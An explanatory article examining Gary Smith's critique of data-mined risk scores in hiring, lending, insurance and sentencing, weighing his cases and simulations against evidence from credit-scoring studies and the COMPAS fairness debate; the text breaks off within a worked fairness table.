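# Gary Smith on black-box algorithms in hiring, lending, insurance and criminal justice

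## What does Gary Smith say about algorithms that judge people?

Gary Smith, an emeritus economist at Pomona College in California, argues that companies and courts trust computer models too much when they decide whom to hire, whom to lend to, what to charge for car insurance and how long to keep someone in prison. He makes this case in four books for Oxford University Press: *The AI Delusion* (2018), *The 9 Pitfalls of Data Science* (2019, with the data analyst Jay Cordes), *The Phantom Pattern Problem* (2020) and *Distrust* (2023). He is also a senior fellow of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, which publishes Mind Matters, a website he often writes for. The Center professes a belief in "human exceptionalism", so it has its own view about people and machines.

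The models Smith criticises mostly turn a person's records into a number. A risk score estimates how likely someone is to default on a loan, crash a car, miss a court date or face arrest again, and a hiring model similarly estimates how well an applicant might do the job. A model is a black box when people cannot see how it reaches its results, either because the owner keeps its workings secret or because they are too complex to follow. Publishing the code doesn't help much if the workings are too complex.

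Smith uses "data mining" to mean searching data for patterns without first having a theory of what should be there. Many practitioners use the term more loosely and without disapproval. Anyone who searches enough columns of data will find some that match the outcome by luck. These matches are called spurious correlations, and there is no reason to expect them to last in new data. Proxies cause a different problem. A proxy is a recorded trait that stands in for another, as a postcode can stand in for race in a city where black and white residents live apart.

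Two things can be correlated for a real reason even if neither causes the other, and such a correlation, unlike a coincidence, can still be used for prediction. In a February 2020 interview, Mind Matters' *Which Career-Limiting Data Mistake Are YOU Most at Risk For?*, Smith mentions a 0.99 correlation between annual beer sales and marriages in the United States. Beer does not cause weddings, but a growing population would increase both numbers, and as long as it did, either would be a fair guide to the other.

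Smith argues that the patterns in these models are largely coincidences, that using them to judge people is unfair, and that people should not hand such decisions to programs they do not understand. One of these claims can be true without the others, since an accurate model may be unfair and a poor one may still do better than a tired loan officer. Smith links them through his explanation of the algorithms' faults. In the Mind Matters interview, he blames their errors and biases on "a misplaced belief in data-mining" and expressly not on programmers' mistakes or prejudices. If he is right, neither better programmers nor more data would fix the problem. Useful relationships are few and coincidental ones multiply with every variable added, so a pattern found in a bigger search is less likely to be useful. Smith calls this the paradox of big data.

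Smith illustrates his argument with five cases. A recruiting firm, a Chinese lender and Philadelphia's probation department used their models on real people. A British insurer announced a scheme but lost permission for it on launch day. The fifth case is a study of face photographs.

### Hiring: Gild and the manga site

Gild, a San Francisco company, sold software that ranked programmers for employers. At its launch in July 2012, the software scanned code that developers had posted on open-source sites and scored its quality based on simplicity, documentation and how many other people used it. DuBois (2012), in *How Gild aims to turn tech hiring on its head*, named Box, Salesforce and Red Hat among the paying customers. Gild had ranked more than a million coders by then, many of whom did not know they were in the database.

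A year later, the model was much broader. Don Peck's *They're Watching You at Work*, published in The Atlantic in December 2013, described a database of six million programmers and a score from 1 to 100. The score also drew on advice people gave in programming forums and the words they used on Twitter and LinkedIn. Gild looked for online habits that went along with good code, then used them to score programmers who had published no code. One such habit was a liking for a particular Japanese manga (comics) site. "Obviously, it's not a causal relationship," Gild's chief scientist, Vivienne Ming, told Peck.

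Smith treats that sentence as an admission. In *The Core Problem with Large Language Models*, a January 2026 article for Mind Matters, he sets it beside a former employee's remark that customers "really, really hate the product." Ming also told Peck, in remarks Smith does not quote there, that the site was a minor item among dozens, that it only "nudges" a score upward, and that Gild kept it only while the correlation lasted. This last point helps Gild's case, but it also fits Smith's argument in *High-tech redlining*, a 2018 essay for Fast Company, that the constant turnover of variables is a sign of coincidence because causal relationships would persist. His suspicion is reasonable, but the turnover doesn't prove it, since a real association can also fade when tastes change.

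Gild's other defence was that ordinary hiring is worse. Its chief executive, Sheeroy Desai, told DuBois that the existing system was "totally biased" towards people with impressive degrees. Knowledge at Wharton's *Mind Your Social Presence* reported the same complaint from Ming, who said that traditional markers can be "profoundly wrong" and that data can find the talent they miss. According to Workinfo's *Applying Big Data to human resources and the search for talent*, she wanted to keep human judgment but give the computer the leading role. Gild's main example was Jade Dominguez, a self-taught programmer with no college education whom it found through its own rankings and hired.

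One good hire by Gild itself is weak evidence that its scores work. Its salespeople also told Peck's employer that nobody with a score above 75 had ever failed a client's coding test. That sounds like stronger evidence, but it came from a sales pitch, and it doesn't show whether the manga site helped predict the results, because Gild was also reading people's code. Reading an applicant's work is about as well grounded in theory as any hiring method. Desai did not know how many people employers had hired through Gild, because the software did not track it. Without that record, Gild had no systematic way to learn whether its high scorers did well in the job. The investment firm Citadel later bought the company, according to *Citadel acquired Gild*, a notice from Motu Novu, which had Gild as a client, but the sale is little evidence for or against the scores.

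### Lending: Yongqianbao and the phone battery

Yongqianbao was a Chinese start-up that made small loans through a phone app, with no loan officer involved. Its model weighed more than 1,000 factors, including how often applicants charged their phones and whether their contacts returned their calls. Smith objects, as he does to Gild, that nobody had a theory of why keeping a phone charged should indicate a reliable borrower. Such a theory is easy to invent (perhaps careful people charge their phones), but Smith would answer that data miners invent theories like this after they find a pattern.

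Yongqianbao's chief executive, Jiao Ke, gave his side in Dai's (2017) China Daily article, *Fintech startup builds 'data detective' to assess loans*. The company claimed to have found over 1,200 "weak features", each with a stable correlation to a person's willingness and capacity to repay. Stability matters because coincidental correlations don't last, but this was the company's own claim and it came without supporting figures. Jiao's stronger argument was about the people whom banks turned away. Many Chinese workers were paid in cash and had no social security record, so banks had no way to assess them. He gave waitresses as an example and thought it a shame to refuse them credit for that reason. Without the phone data, such borrowers would probably get no loan or have to borrow from a friend.

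Unlike Gild, Yongqianbao also had a steady supply of data on outcomes. Jiao said that repayments showed each day whether about 40,000 users were good risks, and that the firm used the results to revise its model. A lender with such data can find out fairly quickly that a pattern has stopped working, at least among the people it lends to.

Smith reports in the 2026 Mind Matters article that the company is no longer in business. He gives no cause, and his word is the only evidence of the closure. Even if the loans went bad, that would not show that the phone data was the cause, since small lenders in China had other problems. The Taipei Times (2017) reported that the authorities issued new rules on microlending in December 2017 out of concern over household debt.

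### Insurance: Admiral and the Facebook posts

Admiral, a large British car insurer, planned to launch a product called firstcarquote on 2 November 2016. The company would analyse the Facebook posts and likes of new drivers who agreed, looking for signs of a careful personality. Smith describes it as a plan to base insurance rates on data-mined Facebook posts, and Facebook's lawyers then blocked it.

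The terms were milder than that suggests. Bacani's *Admiral to set insurance prices based on clients' Facebook data* reports that the scheme was voluntary and offered discounts of 5 to 15 percent, with no increases for anyone. Admiral also claimed to have a theory, citing "a proven link between personality and how people drive" in a statement that appeared in International Business Times' *Facebook posts used to calculate car insurance prices for new drivers*, and the project's leader called firstcarquote "very much a test product". According to Autocar's *Admiral shelves Facebook-snooping insurance product*, the company had compared its personality assessments with data from real insurance claims. So Admiral began with the hypothesis that careful people drive carefully, then looked for evidence of carefulness in an unusual source, Facebook data. It is fair to ask whether a person's likes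 reveal carefulness, but Smith's version conflates that with whether Admiral was mining data blindly.

The promise to offer only discounts does not resolve the concern about fairness, however, because drivers who don't get a discount pay more than those who do. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, a digital-rights organisation, warned in Autocar that people might lose benefits because they do not share enough online.

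Facebook stopped the plan on the day of the launch, Borrell (2016) reported in *Facebook blocks plan to discount car insurance based on social media posts*. Its rules forbade companies to use its data for decisions about eligibility. Admiral then said it would release firstcarquote with "reduced functionality", according to Recombu, a technology website. The Facebook scoring therefore never reached the public. Facebook objected to the use of its data, and the episode does not show whether the scores would have predicted crashes.

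### Probation and parole: Richard Berk and shoe size

Richard Berk, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, has bluntly stated the position that Smith opposes. He told Trey Popp, in a 2017 profile for the university's alumni magazine, that if shoe size or sunspots predicted homicide, he would want to use them "even if I have no idea why it works." He says he is trying to forecast crime, not explain it.

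Philadelphia's adult probation and parole department wanted to know which of the tens of thousands of people under its supervision might kill, and Berk built a model from the records of 30,000 of them. It used facts such as age, earlier gun convictions and years since the last serious offence, not shoe size or sunspots. The technique, a random forest, grows hundreds of decision trees. Each tree sorts people by a different random selection of these facts, and the trees then vote on each person. The forest is a black box because it is too complex for anyone to trace how the votes add up to a forecast. It is not secret, though, since Berk leaves his code open to judges and defendants and has offered to go through it line by line.

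He then ran a holdout test, checking the model on 30,000 cases set aside while it was being built. In 322 of them, the person had been charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years. The forest flagged 1,764 people, 137 of them correctly. More than nine in ten of the flagged people were false alarms, and the model missed over half of the 322. Even so, a flagged person was about seven times as likely to face such a charge as the average person in the sample. A standard regression on the same data flagged two people, one of them correctly. The forest produced so many false alarms partly because officials had decided that missing a killer was ten times as bad as wrongly flagging someone harmless. They later cut the ratio to 2.5 to 1 because the department could not closely supervise so many people.

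Coincidences should not hold up in 30,000 new cases, so this result is evidence against any claim that black boxes find only coincidences. It gives much less support for using a variable like shoe size, because the variables that mattered most in the model, such as age and earlier violent offences, are ones any criminologist would have listed beforehand.

The department has used versions of the tool since 2009, mainly to decide how closely to supervise people. Before that, it tested lighter supervision on a random half of about 1,600 people whom the model rated low-risk, and found no meaningful difference in reoffending over a year.

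The original model included race, and leaving it out raised the forecasting error by roughly 2 percent. The department dropped race from the working version but kept postcodes until 2016. Berk's colleague Charles Loeffler told Popp that "the information sneaks in" through postcodes.

Berk's reply to the charge of unfairness deserves to be taken seriously because he admits that greater accuracy can mean less fairness. He asks his critics to imagine two convicted burglars, alike except that one lives in a neighbourhood where released offenders more often commit new crimes. Is it fair to hold the address against him? Berk responds by asking "How many more homicides are you prepared to tolerate" to have that variable removed. He thinks citizens, not statisticians, have to decide openly how to balance accuracy and fairness. He adds that judges also sentence people by their resemblance to earlier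 offenders, and that nobody can inspect a judge's intuition. He opposes giving the scores any mandatory weight, since they do not reflect what happened at the trial or what the victims said. His view of human judgment is therefore closer to Smith's than the line about sunspots would suggest.

### Criminals by their faces

Smith's most alarming example, and the one furthest from use, is an algorithm meant to identify criminals by their faces. In the 2020 Mind Matters interview, he said two Chinese researchers had reported that it could tell from a scanned photograph, with 89.5 percent accuracy, whether a person was a criminal. The features it relied on included the curve of the lip and the distance between the inner corners of the eyes, as Smith had noted in *High-tech redlining*. The study's reception frightened him. He quoted a prominent data scientist who vouched for its rigour, and a blogger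 who asked what harm it would do to put people who look like criminals in an internment camp.

Smith does not claim that any police force or court adopted the program from this study, and the headline figure would be a poor reason to adopt it. Suppose one person in a hundred is a criminal and the program errs equally often on the guilty and the innocent. Among 10,000 people, it would flag about 90 of the 100 criminals, along with some 1,040 innocent people. It would make these errors even if the pattern it found is real. If the pattern is spurious, or if the two sets of photographs differed in some way unrelated to crime, the program would do even worse on new faces.

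Smith's view has hardly changed since. In his January 2026 Mind Matters article, he again cites Gild, Yongqianbao and Admiral as examples of misplaced faith in data mining, and he omits nearly everything their makers said in reply. He also extends the criticism to large language models (LLMs), which are trained on huge amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt, because he regards them as data mining applied to words instead of numbers.

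## Do patterns found without a theory hold up?

Smith gives his simplest demonstration in a post on the Oxford University Press blog, *AI is dangerous, but not for the reasons you think*. He made up 1,000 people, half with heart attacks and half without, and used a random number generator to fill in what each person spent in 100 categories. The spending could not have been related to heart attacks, yet the people without heart attacks spent more on small appliances and household paper products.

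Most people who saw this result would scoff at it. Smith worries that a program would accept it because it has no information about what heart attacks or paper products are, and that people would have no chance to scoff if the result were hidden in a black box.

The result is about what chance would produce. Researchers conventionally call a pattern statistically significant if luck alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 percent of the time (p < 0.05), so about five in every 100 meaningless categories should appear significant.

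Smith's paradox of big data follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose five facts about people really predict an outcome, and a researcher tests them along with 95 that don't. If all five real predictors pass, about five of the useless facts will also pass by coincidence, so about half the findings are real. With 995 useless facts, about 50 pass by coincidence, and only about one finding in eleven is real. In *Data mining fool's gold* (2020), Smith grants that data mining sometimes discovers useful relationships.

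### Smith's simulation

Smith quantified this in *The paradox of big data* (2020), using artificial data for which he knew the right answer. He randomly generated up to 1,000 candidate variables, all independent of one another. Five "true" variables and some random noise determined the outcome. The other variables, called nuisance variables, were unrelated to it.

A program then searched for predictors by stepwise regression. It added the candidate with the lowest p value, then the next, and stopped when no remaining candidate had a p value below 0.05. Smith used half the observations to build each model and the other half to test it. He ran 100,000 simulations for each combination of settings.

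He also tried leaving out the true variables. With 100 nuisance variables and 100 observations, the program still selected between six and seven variables on average, and the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.549 with the outcomes used to build it. With 1,000 nuisance variables, the correlation was 1.000. (One sentence in the paper gives that figure for 1,000 observations, but the tables show that it is for 1,000 variables.) On fresh data, the average correlation was zero.

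The next table shows the results when the candidates included the five true variables. Each nuisance count is Smith's average number of selected variables multiplied by his figure for the share that were nuisance variables.

| Observations used | Candidates | Variables selected | Of which nuisance | Correlation in data used | Correlation in fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.639 | 0.509 |
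| 50 | 100 | 12.1 | 9.4 | 0.884 | 0.280 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 48.0 | 47.0 | 1.000 | 0.097 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5.0 | 0 | 0.648 | 0.645 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 9.8 | 4.8 | 0.660 | 0.632 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 80.5 | 75.5 | 0.791 | 0.503 |

With 50 observations and 1,000 candidate variables, the model looks perfect but is nearly useless. With 1,000 observations and 100 candidates, about half the selected variables are nuisance variables, but the model still predicts fresh data nearly as well as one that had only the true variables to choose from. "Big data" can mean many facts about each person or data on many people, and the paradox applies when there are many facts about each person but too few people.

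Smith also warns of crowding out, in which nuisance variables take the place of true ones. Later tests may identify the nuisance variables but won't restore the true ones. With 100 observations and 100 candidates, the model lacked at least one true variable 50.2 percent of the time. Most of this loss came from having too few observations. With the same 100 observations and no nuisance variables, the program still found only 4.5 of the five true variables on average, compared with about 4.3 when there were 95 nuisance variables. Crowding out was severe with 50 observations and 1,000 candidates, where the program found only about one true variable. With 1,000 observations, it found practically all five.

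### Does a holdout test solve the problem?

Smith thinks patterns found without a theory do not hold up. If one in 20 random pairings of variables looks significant in the data used for the search, one in 20 of those will look significant again in the holdout data, so one in 400 passes twice. The figure falls to one in 800 if the relationship must also point in the same direction both times, as a sensible test would require. A program whose pattern fails can search for another, and with enough variables it will eventually find one that passes.

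Conversable Economist's *Sounding an Alarm on Data Mining* quotes an example in which Smith searched Donald Trump's tweets using ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and predicts each part from the other nine. He found that the low temperature in Moscow was 3.3°F higher for each standard-deviation increase in Trump's use of the word "ever" four days earlier.

This is a strong objection to reusing the same holdout data, but a much weaker one to a single test of a finished model. Smith's worthless models had an average correlation of zero on fresh data, which is what the test is supposed to reveal. A holdout test also filters out most nuisance variables. Of 1,000, about 50 would pass the first test, and only one or two would also pass the holdout test in the same direction. Chance correlations are also smaller in large samples. The correlation between two unrelated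 variables typically differs from zero by about 0.14 with 50 observations, but by only 0.006 with 30,000, the number of cases in Richard Berk's test of his homicide forecasts.

### What better methods can change

With 100 candidate variables and 1,000 observations, about 4.8 nuisance variables got into Smith's models. This is close to the 4.75 expected from the p < 0.05 threshold alone, since 95 of the candidates were nuisance variables (95 × 0.05 = 4.75). The choice of threshold in effect set the number of coincidences, and a stricter one would have let in fewer.

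The econometrician David Hendry and his colleagues developed methods that limit how many coincidences pass a significance test, according to an article defending the methods on VoxEU, an economics website. Their rule sets the threshold no higher than one divided by the number of candidate variables. For 1,000 variables, that means p below 0.001, which lets in about one coincidence on average. A stricter threshold also rejects some real but weak relationships. One that would pass the usual 5 percent threshold 84 percent of the time passes a 1 percent threshold only 66 percent of the time. For a stronger relationship, the drop is small, from 98 to 92 percent.

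The article also criticizes stepwise regression, which it calls "unwise regression," because adding variables one at a time can miss two that matter together but cancel out when considered alone. Hendry's method tests variables in large blocks instead. In one application, it started with more than 480 possible explanations for atmospheric carbon dioxide and only about 250 monthly observations, and ended with fewer than 20 variables. Smith maintains that his results come from data mining itself, not from the stepwise procedure. He is right about the general problem, but the number of coincidences in his tables depends heavily on the threshold he used.

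The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Hendry's approach lets researchers keep the variables that theory recommends and apply the strict threshold only to the others. Smith accepts an alternative to choosing variables by hand. Ridge regression and related methods shrink the estimated effects towards zero, so that no single coincidence has much influence, and Bayesian methods let experts state in advance which effects they find plausible.

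None of these checks helps if conditions later change. A holdout sample or a larger sample from the same months as the original data shares that period's conditions. Hendry's methods can detect shifts that have already happened, but not one that comes after the model goes into use.

Google Flu Trends, another example that Conversable Economist takes from Smith, estimated flu cases from Google searches. After a promising start, it overestimated them in 100 of the next 108 weeks, by an average of nearly 100 percent. Smith presents this as a failure of data mining. But the forecasts failed even though there was a good theoretical reason to expect a connection between searches and cases, since people who have flu search for information about it.

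### Tests on borrowers and drivers

Simulations show what can go wrong. Some good studies of actual borrowers and drivers test whether the odd data that Smith mocks fails in practice.

Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied about 270,000 purchases from a German online furniture shop that shipped goods before collecting payment. They used ten facts the shop could record when a customer visited or registered, such as the device type, the email provider, the time of day and whether the customer mistyped the email address. They counted a customer as having defaulted if the customer still had not paid after three reminders and the shop passed the claim to a debt collector.

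About 0.9 percent of customers with a credit score defaulted. The rate was 5.1 percent for those who mistyped their email address and 2.0 percent for those who bought at night. It was 1.8 percent for those who ordered from an Android device and 1.1 percent for those who used Apple's iOS.

The researchers compared models by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as a greater risk than a randomly chosen customer who paid. Guessing scores 50 percent. A conventional credit score had an AUC of 68.3 percent, the ten facts 69.6 percent, and the two together 73.6 percent. When the researchers built the model on one random half of the data and tested it on the other, the AUC for the ten facts fell by less than one percentage point. The ten facts scored about 68 percent for customers with no credit score, the group that Yongqianbao said it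 wanted to serve. In the version published in 2020, Berg and colleagues also report that using such data reduces default rates.

This is strong evidence against dismissing a variable because it looks trivial. It is weaker evidence for blind searching, since there were only ten variables and earlier work gave reasons to expect most of them to matter. The random halves also came from the same 15 months, so the test provides little evidence of how long the patterns last.

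*Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* (Björkegren and Grissen, 2017) comes closer to the conditions Smith fears, with some 5,500 variables derived from the call and text records of only 7,068 people. A South American phone company had moved these people from prepaid to monthly billing, and about 11 percent failed to pay on time. Björkegren and Grissen share Smith's concern about spurious correlations, so they chose measures with some intuitive link to repayment, such as how erratically people used their phones. Grissen had worked for a company that develops credit scores of this kind, although not all the results favor such scores.

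Their standard models had AUCs of 71 to 77 percent when tested on other people from the same period, while models using credit bureau records had AUCs of 51 to 57 percent. They then built the models on customers who switched early and tested them on those who switched later. One standard model's AUC fell from 71 to 63 percent and another's from 76 to 60. Models designed to ignore differences between weeks scored lower in the first test, at 62 to 63 percent, and scored 59 to 64 in the second. All of them still beat the credit bureau models, which scored 55 to 58.

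Much of the apparent accuracy disappeared in the later test, but enough remained to be useful. That test covered only one period and used shorter phone histories, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. A lender that had looked only at the first results would have overestimated the later accuracy.

More recent fieldwork suggests that lenders seldom rely on data alone. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, found that people had to use their own judgement, drawing on local knowledge of borrowing habits, to make the data usable. It also found that combining fixed facts such as age and gender with changing behavioural data left more room for misinterpretation and bias.

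Car insurance provides the largest test. In US states that allow it, about 95 percent of car insurers use scores derived from credit history to predict claims, according to an estimate cited in *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2026) from the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. It isn't obvious why an unpaid credit card bill should predict a car crash, and Congress told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, to investigate.

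For *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), the FTC assembled a database of 1.4 million policies. Drivers in the lowest tenth of scores cost insurers nearly twice as much in property-damage claims as drivers in the highest tenth. After the FTC adjusted for age, driving history and other standard factors, the lowest-scoring drivers still cost 1.7 times as much.

The FTC also did its own data mining. It began with 180 facts from credit reports, selected the 15 that best predicted claims, and checked the resulting score against later claims by other people, on roughly 800,000 policies. The score still separated higher-risk from lower-risk drivers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that such a search finds mostly coincidences. But a credit-data company had developed the 180 candidates for this purpose, so they were not a random collection.

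But the link between the insurers' existing scores and collision claims was much weaker in the following six months, which the FTC thought might mean that scores become less predictive with age. Even in the riskiest tenth, there were only about 12 collision claims a year for every 100 cars. An insurer can learn something about a large group of drivers from the score, but very little about whether any one of them will make a claim.

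### Can a silly marker have a cause behind it?

Smith accepts that a pattern found without a theory may hold up, as long as there is a reason for it. In *The paradox of big data*, he imagines pebbles from a 3D printer that assigns colour and bumpiness independently. If the yellow ones happen to be bumpier, the pattern will probably fail with the next batch. But if pebbles in a lake are yellow and bumpy for some scientific reason, the pattern may be useful even to someone who doesn't know the reason.

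Several of the German shop's markers meet that requirement fairly well. Berg and colleagues cite research showing that owning an Apple device is one of the best predictors of a high income. They also estimate that 10 to 15 percent of the defaults were fraud, and fraudsters who create email addresses in bulk tend to put numbers in them. Björkegren and Grissen offer a possible explanation for one of the facts Smith ridicules in Yongqianbao's model, whether people return an applicant's calls. They suggest that returned calls may indicate stronger social connections, which could help a borrower succeed in business. They do not report how well that fact predicts repayment, and neither study covers battery charging.

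Explanations are easy to invent, though. Berg and colleagues mention a lender, Pentaquark, whose model turns down applicants who write a lot about their souls on Facebook, supposedly because such people think about the distant future and neglect the fine print. That may be true, but Smith distrusts this kind of after-the-fact explanation. People rely on imagination both when they scoff at a pattern and when they explain it, so neither response is a reliable guide to whether the pattern is real. Repeated successful predictions about new people in later periods are better evidence.

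Nobody has yet settled on why insurance scores predict claims. The FTC considered whether people who are careful with money also drive carefully, and whether drivers with low scores drive more miles or are under more stress. Another possibility was that they spend less on maintenance, which should matter most for old cars. The gap between low and high scorers was slightly larger for the oldest cars (1.81 times, against 1.68 for the newest), but most of it remained for new cars. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) objected that if insurers need not show a connection, they could price by hair colour. This is a reasonable objection to letting insurers use whatever they like, but it does not show that credit history fails to predict claims.

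*Pricing Protection* (Blonz, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on home insurance, analysed 70 million policies and found that homeowners with low credit scores paid 24 percent more for the same coverage. Maintenance again explained little, since the price gap also existed for new homes. The paper found some evidence that owners with low scores are more likely to file a claim after damage, perhaps because they cannot afford repairs. The researchers had claims data only by postal area, not by policy, so they could not test this explanation directly. If something similar happens with car insurance, a low score may partly predict who files a claim rather than who drives badly.

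A pattern with a real cause may also fail to last, because people can change their behavior in response to the model. Berg and colleagues point out that some of their markers, such as owning the newest phone, are expensive to fake. But anyone can type their name with capital letters, and once applicants learn that this helps, it may stop distinguishing good borrowers from bad ones.

### Are language models more of the same?

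In his January 2026 article for Mind Matters, Smith argues that LLMs, like older data-mining programs, cannot tell sense from nonsense because they cannot relate their data to the real world. He expects that making the models larger will not help.

A year earlier, in the January 2025 Mind Matters podcast *The Hype and Limitations of Generative AI*, Smith had applied this to prediction. He said that people can make reasonable if imperfect predictions about who will commit a crime, have a car accident or do a job well, but that LLMs "have no way of making reliable predictions."

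Smith's evidence was mostly about other things. He had asked OpenAI's o1 model how a man and a goat could cross a river with a boat, and received a long, muddled plan in which the goat ended up taking the boat across alone. Microsoft's Copilot had wrongly told him that Russia had sent about 49 bears into space. Three of the four references Copilot cited were discussions of this same error, two of them by Smith.

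These are real failures, but they differ from the paper-products pattern in his heart-attack data, which appeared by chance in a small random sample. Smith attributes the bears example partly to false text that chatbots had added to the internet. His examples are also poor evidence of what LLMs can predict now, because getting a puzzle wrong doesn't show that a model would forecast badly, and the models he tried are long out of date. In one respect, LLMs weaken his older argument. He complained that a program could not scoff at the idea that paper products prevent heart attacks, but a current LLM will readily call that a coincidence if asked, whether or not this counts as understanding.

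Predicting world events is also a different task from predicting one person's conduct. Before an election or a war, there is usually a lot of public reporting, and a forecaster can revise the odds as news arrives. A lender has to decide on the day of the application, using a few records about someone nobody has written about. Whether that person repays may depend on an illness or a job loss that hasn't happened yet, and no skill at finding patterns in text can supply that information. Lenders also see repayment only from people who got credit, as Björkegren and Grissen note, so they may never learn that a model wrongly rejected good borrowers.

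## Are the decisions unfair, and does secrecy make them worse?

A lender could predict repayment well and still treat people unfairly. Smith makes the moral case most fully in *High-tech redlining*, which takes its name from maps that the federal Home Owners' Loan Corporation drew during the Great Depression. The agency graded neighbourhoods from A to D and coloured the D areas red. Many banks had their own maps, and one in Los Angeles marked areas for "concentrations of Japanese and Negroes." Congress outlawed redlining in 1968. Smith thinks black-box algorithms are bringing it back in a form that may be worse, because their workings are often hidden and they are not limited to particular neighbourhoods.

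Smith objects that coincidental markers can favour one group over another. He asks how fair it is if a Mexican-American woman loses out because she doesn't visit a manga site popular with white male engineers, or if a lender counts unanswered calls against people whose religion forbids using the phone on certain days. He also says it is "not moral or ethical" to penalise people for traits they share with a group merely because an algorithm has linked those traits to behaviour.

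Evidence that a marker really predicts would answer the complaint about coincidence, but not the complaint about group characteristics, which applies however good the statistics are. As Smith words it, though, the second complaint is too broad. An insurer that charges 18-year-olds more penalises the careful ones for what other 18-year-olds do, and a loan officer who distrusts applicants with three missed payments is also judging them by how similar people behaved. Smith himself says people can make reasonable predictions about who will commit a crime or crash a car, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without comparing the person to others.

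It is easier to defend the narrower principle that some traits, such as race, should not count against anyone even if they are predictive. Chesterman (2020), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, applies this principle to sentencing. Nobody would tolerate a judge who gave people of one race longer sentences because statistics suggested it, and he argues that nobody should accept this from software either. Smith is close to this view on bail and parole, where he says gender, race and sexual orientation should not matter.

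### A useless marker and an unequal one

Smith also writes that an algorithm using coincidental correlations to judge applicants is "almost surely biased." This conflates two faults, failing to predict outcomes and tracking race or sex, and a marker can have either one without the other.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 10 percent of each group would be excellent at it. Suppose also that 20 percent of the men and only 5 percent of the women visit a certain website, and that visiting it has nothing to do with skill. If the employer interviews only visitors, it interviews 200 men and 50 women. About 20 of those men and five of those women would be excellent, the same 10 percent the employer would get by choosing applicants at random. But an excellent woman has only a quarter of an excellent man's chance of an interview.

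Now suppose that visitors of both sexes are twice as likely as other applicants to be excellent. The marker now helps the employer find excellent applicants, since they make up 20 percent of interviewees, but women still get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate. A marker can also be useless without treating the sexes unequally. Interviewing only people with an odd number of letters in their surname wouldn't help an employer find excellent applicants, but it probably wouldn't favour either sex.

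American lawyers call the website rule's effect disparate impact, meaning that a rule looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group, whatever the employer intended. Under a rule of thumb in federal hiring guidance from 1978, a ratio below 0.8 between the lower group's selection rate and the higher group's is a warning sign. Here the ratio is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25. The employer can still defend the rule by showing that it is job-related and necessary to the business. That defence would fail if the website marker had nothing to do with skill, but it might succeed if the marker predicted skill. Even then, an applicant could win by pointing to an equally good method that shut out fewer women, perhaps a coding test.

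Another problem with "almost surely biased" is that pure coincidences are unlikely to hurt the same group every time. In a model with fifty coincidental patterns, some would favour men and others women, so their effects would partly cancel out. When a model keeps disadvantaging the same group, it is worth looking for a cause other than coincidence.

### What went wrong with Amazon's hiring tool?

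Amazon abandoned recruiting software that was biased against women. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reports that a team began building the programs in 2014 to rate job candidates from one to five stars. Smith explains that the programs learned from ten years of résumés and favoured people like the mostly male staff Amazon had hired. They marked down graduates of all-women's colleges and candidates who had played on women's sports teams.

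Smith blames data mining for such biases, not programmers. He has a point about the programmers. Logg (2019) notes in *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization* that gender was not an input, and the tool could favor men without anyone intending it to. Goodman (2018), a former lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), explains that software told to find résumés like those of a mostly male workforce will tend to reproduce that workforce.

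In his essay for IAI News, Smith lists the women's-college pattern alongside the claim that breakfast cereal predicts a baby's sex. The cereal pattern is a coincidence and should vanish in new data. The college pattern reflected whom Amazon had hired, so it would have survived a holdout test on the company's other past résumés, and ten more years of similar hiring would have made it stronger. If the aim was to find good engineers, that pattern was the wrong thing to learn, and the tool learned it because people had made those hiring decisions and other people chose to use them as the standard.

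The remedy is different too. More observations and stricter tests weed out coincidences, but Amazon needed a better target, such as how well people did the job once hired, though managers' ratings can also be biased. The team tried to stop the system from using the offending factors. It concluded that it could not keep the software from discriminating in new ways, Fortune (2018) reported, and Amazon ended the project at the start of 2017. Problems in the underlying data also led to rather random recommendations, which fits Smith's account much better than the women's colleges example does. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

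### COMPAS and two meanings of fair

The argument over race and risk scores has mostly been about COMPAS, a commercial product that uses defendants' criminal files and an interview to rate from one to ten how likely they are to commit more crimes. Smith does not mention it in *High-tech redlining* or in his January 2026 article; his criminal-justice example is Richard Berk's willingness to use shoe size. COMPAS does not use race as an input, but Nautilus' *Are algorithms building the new infrastructure of racism* points out that some of its questions are closely related to race, such as whether the defendant lives in a neighbourhood with "much crime" or has had trouble finding work above the minimum wage.

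In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the two years after they were scored. *Machine Bias* reported that the software was wrong about black and white defendants at roughly the same rate, but made different kinds of mistakes. Of the defendants who were not arrested again, 44.9 percent of black defendants had been rated higher-risk, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants. Of those who were arrested again, 47.7 percent of white defendants had been rated low-risk, compared with 28.0 percent of black defendants.

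Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a given score meant much the same for both races. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) notes that various academics also questioned ProPublica's analysis. Among defendants rated higher-risk in ProPublica's own data, 63 percent of black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants were arrested again.

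Both sides' numbers were correct. A score is calibrated if people with the same score are rearrested at the same rate, whatever their group. In each group in the invented example below, 60 percent of the people flagged as high-risk are rearrested, as are 20 percent of the people who aren't flagged.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged as high-risk | 50 | 25 |
| Flagged and rearrested | 30 | 15 |
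| Not flagged but rearrested | 10 | 15 |
| Rearrested in total | 40 | 30 |
| Share of the harmless wrongly flagged | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
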